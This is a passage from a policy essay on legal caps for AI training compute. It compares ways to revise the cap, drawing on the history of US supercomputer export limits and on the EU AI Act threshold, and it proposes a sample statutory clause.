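Exemptions could make a lower cap much easier to accept by allowing some of the useful work it would otherwise stop. Yudkowsky considered exempting systems trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet and below the level where they start talking or planning, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. Scher and colleagues also propose such exemptions. However, someone would have to examine the data and code of every exempt run, and applications would increase as the cap fell. The drug-design tool that listed poisons also showed that a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety. An exemption might do the most good in biology, but a mistake there might also be the hardest to contain.

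Another option is to let capabilities spread and rely on the defences that Heim and Pilz hope leading developers will build with their better models. In the calculation above, defences would have to cut each actor's risk by about a third every year to keep the total risk at 2 per cent while the number of actors grew from 20 to 147. That might be possible in cyber security, where one fix can reach millions of computers at once. Heim and Pilz doubt it would work in biotechnology, which may greatly favour the attacker.

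Scher and colleagues think that at least one new technology will almost certainly prove both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Even where defences eventually succeed, they expect a period when AI systems can attack infrastructure that nobody has secured yet. A cap makes it harder to secure that infrastructure during this period, because the leading developers may have no better model than the attackers. Defences can therefore justify keeping a cap fixed for longer, but only for dangers that people have already identified and know how to counter.

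### A cap that expires

Legislators could also give the cap an end date, so that it lapses before enforcement fails. Gan lists an earlier restart among the ways to keep an agreement credible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040. The agreement in Gan's basic example would hold for far less than five years.

When a cap expires, training compute can jump suddenly. If the cap lapsed after five years, a developer with $1.9 billion could afford about 7.3 × 10^27 operations, 73 times the cap. It would also have five years of better methods that nobody had tried at that scale. Whether such a jump is safer than steady growth depends on what people learned while the cap was in force. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent. Doubling the pause to 24 months matters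 less than the assumption about what happens afterwards. The longer pause cuts the probability to 7 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger for both, but leaves it at 79 per cent if each country runs its programme to completion.

Scher and colleagues would end the cap when certain conditions were met, not on a set date. These might include several years of researchers solving problems in controlling AI systems, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades if the problems turned out to be hard. Under their approach, development would not restart merely because a deadline had passed, but the cap may have to withstand pressures that a short pause would avoid.

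### When to lower, hold or raise the cap

Lowering the cap makes most sense when training methods are still improving quickly and tests suggest that the best capped models are nearing an ability nobody can defend against. It also requires good records of where the chips are. Without them, each cut would mainly bind the developers least likely to cause trouble, though it could still prevent an accident by a careless but law-abiding company.

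A fixed cap is reasonable while the margin is wide or when limits on research have made algorithmic progress very slow. In either case, cheaper chips would be a reason to spend more on enforcement, but they would be a reason to lower the cap only if models trained within it were already dangerous enough that the number of people training them mattered.

Raising the cap should require evidence that larger models would be safe or that the original number was too cautious. A fall in the price of computing is not evidence of either. It would also be a poor reason to raise the cap that violations are hard to find, because raising it until they were easy to find would make many of today's violations legal.

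Delay is the main danger for the hypothetical law, which caps training runs at 10^26 but neither tracks chips nor restricts research. Better methods would use up a safety margin of unknown size, while chips would reach unrecorded owners. By the time legislators saw enough evidence to lower the cap, officials might no longer be able to enforce the new one. Legislators would do better to start tracking chips at once and make any large cut early, while most of the world's AI computing is still in a few big data centres.

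## Writing the rule for changing the number

If a cap of 10^26 operations may have to come down later, the law needs to specify who can lower it, on what evidence, and how soon the new cap applies. The law could set a schedule of cuts, tie the cap to a published index, let an expert body set the number, or leave every change to the legislature or the treaty parties.

A sudden gain in efficiency is a good test of all four. Suppose researchers publish a method that makes training ten times as efficient. A run at the cap of 10^26 operations would then match one that needed 10^27 the month before, and somebody would have to cut the cap to 10^25 to cancel the gain.

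| Design | Who sets the number | Evidence | Speed | After a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The legislators who pass the law | A forecast made at the start | On known dates | Nothing changes unless legislators amend the law |
| Published index | Whoever compiles the index | The latest measurements | At each publication | The cap falls at the next update, if the index captures the gain |
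| Expert body | An agency or international official | Anything the body considers relevant | From one day to several years | The cap can fall at once, if the body acts and nobody overrules it |
| Legislature or treaty parties | A majority, or every party | Reports, hearings and lobbying | Usually months or longer | The cap falls late, if enough members agree |

US limits on exports of fast computers provide the best evidence of how such rules work in practice. The government had to revise the limits repeatedly as ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed them.

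### The American limits on computer exports

In 1992 American companies needed a licence to export computers faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government wanted to keep such machines from foreign militaries, which could use them to design nuclear weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for members of Congress, traces how the limit rose over the next decade. For 1996 onwards, the table gives the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

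| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The Commerce Department's definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Technology had overtaken the old definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | A Stanford study concluded that the government could no longer control slower machines |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
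| August 2000 | 28,000 | Computers of this speed were widely on sale |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could increasingly get the same power by linking smaller machines |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A forecast that servers of this speed would soon be common |

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years. That is an average doubling about every ten months. (A single H100 is roughly 5,000 times as fast as the 2002 limit, though the two figures count different kinds of operation.)

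In late 1997 an official from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) told Congress that it was impossible to control the spread of computers below 4,000 MTOPS. The official expected a limit of 2,000 MTOPS to cover fast video games within a year or two, and argued that a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS anyway.

Congress disagreed, and after American computers turned up at weapons laboratories in Russia and China, it passed a law in November 1997 that required exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If one of several government departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the level for these notices, but only six months after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, what military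 uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security.

The waiting period soon led to a notice level that lasted only 22 days. The Federal Register (2000) announced that the level would rise to 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001, a figure the government considered "a realistic and enforceable control level". By then Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days, and President Clinton had sent a new report in January. The next level, 85,000 MTOPS, took effect on 20 March, according to an archived Commerce Department page, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*.

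GAO repeatedly found fault with the government's reasoning. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that exports of the machines could not be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) showed a more basic problem with the limits, which was that engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, although running them was harder than building them.

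The increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a forecast from the computer industry. The President's report named ten companies that would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. When GAO contacted them that spring, only one was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign suppliers itself, because officials felt the industry had made its case informally. The President's report also did not assess what China or Russia could do with the faster machines. Commerce replied that it had reviewed the question thoroughly. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but still thought clusters had made the controls ineffective. The limit stayed at 190,000 until 2006.

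By then the unit, MTOPS, was out of date. The Stanford study had called it a poor basis for export controls in 1995, but the government did not replace it for more than ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula overstated a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two because it counted short, low-precision operations, which even cheap chips could by then do quickly. The new formula counted only 64-bit arithmetic. It multiplied the speed of vector processors, the kind in specialised supercomputers, by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", or trillions of weighted operations per second.

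While making the change, officials noticed that a separate rule on licence applications still used 500 MTOPS, which they had "repeatedly overlooked" when raising the main limit. GAO reviewed the new limit in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) and again found that the President's report did not fully meet the three requirements Congress had set in 1997.

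### What carries over to a training cap

The export limits applied to a machine's speed at the time of sale, not to the total operations its owner ran on it. They were also trigger thresholds, so a company that wanted to sell a faster machine could apply for a licence and usually got one. In 2001 the Commerce Department approved 15 of the 16 applications it received for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

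A training cap would also face different pressure to change than the export limit did. Ordinary products kept exceeding that limit, and companies that wanted to sell them lobbied to raise it. A cap of 10^26 operations will not affect video games, since a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 8,000 years to reach it. Leading developers would still want a higher cap, but better training methods would give the regulator a reason to lower it.

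A cap needs a slow procedure for increases and a fast one for cuts. A six-month wait before an increase gives legislators time to stop a mistake, but the same wait before a cut gives developers time to finish their largest runs. OpenAI could complete about 50 runs at the cap in 180 days with half of the chips it had at the end of 2025.

The way officials chose the American limit is a more direct warning for AI regulators. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had based the figure of 190,000 on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on what a foreign military could do with such computers. A regulator that could no longer find small illegal data centres might likewise raise a training cap to a level it thought it could enforce. Officials also depended on manufacturers to tell them what would soon be on sale. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers,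 who know their own methods best and have a financial interest in a high cap.

### Schedules and indexes

A fixed schedule is the most predictable design. A company buying chips in 2026 would know how large a run it could do in 2030, and lobbyists would have to change the law to get a different number. Its weakness is that it depends on a single forecast. Suppose a law divides the cap by three each year. If methods improve sixfold a year, the best capped models after five years will match a run of 3.2 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, capped models will match a run of just 3 × 10^24, and the law will have banned many models weaker than those it allowed in 2026.

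A tenfold jump would not change the schedule. If progress then returned to threefold a year, the annual cuts would offset the new progress but not the jump, so capped models would stay ten times ahead of what the drafters intended.

An index could correct for such errors, because each year's cap would depend on measured progress:

- New cap = old cap ÷ measured gain in training efficiency

The gain is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues' estimates from Meta's Llama models ranged from fourfold a year for one family to twentyfold for another. A cap of 10^26 would fall after a year to 2.5 × 10^25 if the index used the lower figure and to 5 × 10^24 if it used the higher one. Averaging over three years would make the cap steadier, but a sudden tenfold gain would then reduce it by only a factor of about 2.2 in the first year.

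Developers could also influence the index. If good test results led to a lower cap, a company would have a reason to keep its best methods private or withhold its strongest models from testing. The tests would become useless once most models got nearly everything right, and somebody would have to choose new ones. A bad measure can stay in use for a long time once many rules depend on it, as the MTOPS formula did. Its replacement wasn't purely objective either, since the Bureau of Industry and Security described the weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation.

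An index works better as evidence than as a formula that sets the cap automatically, because a regulator can discount a benchmark that has become too easy or a surprising result that depends on one model.

### Discretion in the EU and in MIRI's draft

The EU gives this kind of discretion to the European Commission. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It would do so through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block such an act, but they don't have to negotiate its text.

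The Commission had not used the power by the summer of 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that apparently made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported on 9 April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The version of the Act consolidated on 27 July still had the original number. It is unclear how far the review has got since then.

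The wording would work badly for a cap. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models could reasonably rise as those models improve. Better algorithms could also justify lowering it, because a smaller run would produce the same capability. The Commission can weigh these considerations when it sets a trigger threshold, but a cap needs a stated aim, such as keeping the best legal model below a certain level of capability.

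After a tenfold gain, the Commission would have to draft an amendment and wait for possible objections. In the meantime, it could designate an individual model as one with systemic risk even if the model fell below the threshold. This safeguard is useful in a law that regulates finished models, but it comes too late in a law meant to stop people from training such models.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would allow much faster changes. The Director-General of the agreement's technical body could change a training threshold immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The council would appoint the Director-General for a four-year term and could dismiss them at any time.

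The Director-General could therefore cut the threshold on the day the new method appeared. But the cut would lapse after 30 days if either the United States or China refused to extend it, and the country whose researchers had found the method might well refuse. A Director-General who wanted to keep the job might also hesitate to act against either country's wishes.

The draft's other safeguards would limit the damage from a veto. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could withhold it. The new method would not be on the list of approved techniques, and the technical body could order developers to pause a whole class of runs if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. If China vetoed a lower threshold, for example, American inspectors could still refuse to approve the runs that the old threshold allowed. The hypothetical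 law, which permits any run up to 10^26, has no such safeguards, so it would rely more on its emergency procedure.

The draft is unclear about what would happen to a run already under way when the threshold fell. Governments would have to halt any run they discovered above the threshold, and it could resume only with the technical body's approval. Read literally, the rule would apply even to a run that was legal when it started.

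### Amendment by legislators or treaty parties

Legislators have the strongest claim to decide how much useful AI to give up for safety, and they can act faster than their reputation suggests. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) dates the draft of a package of amendments to 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and national governments adopted the package as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July 2026, 231 days later. The EU amended the AI Act through its full legislative process before the Commission had used its simpler power to change one number.

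International agreement on the computer export limits took about as long. The United States coordinated these limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on controls for weapons and for goods with military uses. The United States proposed the new unit and limit to the group in April 2005, and its 40 members agreed to them that December.

In both cases, many of the people involved already wanted the change. When people disagree about a change, a number can stay in place for years. President Clinton concluded in January 2001 that there was no meaningful standard for controlling computer exports and wanted to end the controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of that law.

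Agreement among countries can also break down. In 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the other Wassenaar members, whose limit was still 28,000. American exporters gained an advantage, and State Department officials warned that agreement on other controls might become harder to reach. If one party raised a training cap in the same way, its developers could train far larger models than anyone else's, and the other parties would probably abandon the cap too.

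### A sample clause

The clause below is for a national law that caps training compute at 10^26 operations. It lets a regulator, here called the Compute Office, make most cuts to the cap and leaves increases to the legislature.

1. Nobody may perform a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Other rules that depend on the cap must refer to this paragraph and not repeat the number.
2. By 1 March each year, the Office must publish a review. It must estimate how much training efficiency has improved, report tests of the most capable models trained near the cap, and give the cost of a capped run using both rented and purchased chips. It must also estimate how many organisations could pay for a capped run and how small a facility could exceed the cap in 100 days. The Office may withhold only details that would help someone build a dangerous model.
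3. The Office may lower the cap if a review shows that capped models are approaching a dangerous ability, or that more organisations can train models that are already dangerous. In any 12 months it may lower the cap to no less than a third of its previous level, or a tenth after the first review. New runs must obey the lower cap from the day of the announcement. If the legislature rejects the cut within 90 days, the old cap returns.
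4. Only the legislature may raise the cap, and only after the Office has published evidence that larger models would be safe. Cheaper computing is not such evidence, and neither is difficulty in finding violations.
5. When the Office lowers the cap, each developer may finish one run that it had already registered and begun. The developer must finish within 12 months and use only the methods it registered.
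6. People may keep using models that were legal when their developers trained them. All further training of such a model may use no more than a tenth of the current cap in total.
7. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the Office may immediately lower the cap to as little as a tenth of its current level. Every run above the new cap must stop, including those protected by paragraph 5. The head must publish the reasons within 14 days. The cut ends after 12 months, or when the legislature rejects it, unless the legislature makes it permanent. It does not count towards the limit in paragraph 3.
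8. If the Office has not published its review by 1 June, the cap falls by half until it does.
9. If the cost of a capped run has halved since the last enforcement plan, using whichever of the two costs in paragraph 2 is lower, the Office must publish a new plan and budget.
10. The Office may update the way developers count operations, but no update may legalise a run that the old count prohibited.

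Paragraph 8 responds to the EU's experience with its threshold. It gives developers a reason to demand the review on time, because a delay would hurt them. The larger first cut in paragraph 3 lets the Office correct a bad starting number while most AI computing is still in a few big data centres.

Allowing each developer to finish only one run stops large companies from starting dozens in February, just before the review. The 12-month deadline gives smaller companies time to finish, since a capped run takes about a year on 8,000 H100s. A shorter deadline would favour companies with more chips.

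Paragraph 6 is the hardest to enforce. Inspectors could check further training by a large company, but anyone could download an open model and train it in secret. The limit would mainly prevent a legal business in upgrading old models. It uses MIRI's ratio between the limits for new and later training, but starts from a cap a hundred times higher.

Under this clause, the Office could respond to the tenfold gain by cutting the cap to 10^25 the same day. The cut would last long enough for the legislature to act, even if it took the 231 days the EU needed. If the legislature did nothing, the Office could still make an ordinary cut to 3.3 × 10^25 after its next review. Models trained at that cap would match models trained with 3.3 × 10^26 operations using the old methods, so the cut would offset only part of the gain.

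Steady progress could be harder to handle than a jump. If methods improved sixfold a year and the Office could cut the cap to no less than a third of its previous level each year, then after five years, models trained at the cap would match a run of 3.2 × 10^27 operations. The larger first cut would bring that down to just under 10^27. A legislature that believed the sixfold estimate should allow larger annual cuts, but then a mistaken review would also do more harm.

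The clause can't bind a later legislature, which could repeal paragraph 4 and raise the cap without evidence, though it would have to do so openly. The American export law required the President to provide evidence for each increase, but GAO could only criticise a weak report after the President had sent it to Congress.

### The clause on a fast and a slow price path

The table applies the clause to the slowest and fastest price paths considered earlier, starting from a cost of $192 million. In one case the Office never needs to lower the cap, and in the other it lowers the cap to a third of its previous level every year.

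| Result | Price-performance up 6% a year | Price-performance up 66% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after five years, cap unchanged | $144 million | $15 million |
| Cost after five years, cap cut to a third each year | $590,000 | $63,000 |
| First new enforcement plan, cap unchanged | Year 12 | Year 2 |

If the cap stays the same, the price path determines how often the Office has to strengthen enforcement. On the fast path, the cost of a capped run would halve every two reviews. On the slow path, falling prices alone wouldn't require the Office to change its first plan for more than a decade, though power use or smuggling might require a change sooner.

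The Office could not lower the cap just because computing had become cheaper. On the fast path, the number of organisations in the earlier example would grow from 20 to about 250 in five years. The Office could lower the cap in response only if tests showed that capped models were dangerous in the hands of that many organisations.

If the Office lowers the cap to a third of its previous level every year, the cost of a capped run falls by at least two-thirds a year on either path. Paragraph 9 would then require a new enforcement plan after every review. That would be a heavy burden for a small agency, but each cut would also make illegal runs cheaper and the sites capable of them harder to find.

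The events of 2026 show why the clause uses the lower of two costs. A regulator that looked only at H100 rents, which rose for most of the year, would have seen no need for a new plan, even though companies able to buy the newest chips could get the same computing speed for less than half the price. Because the review is annual, the regulator could still notice a sudden change late. At the pace of improvement that began in mid-2024, the cost of a capped run could nearly halve between reviews.
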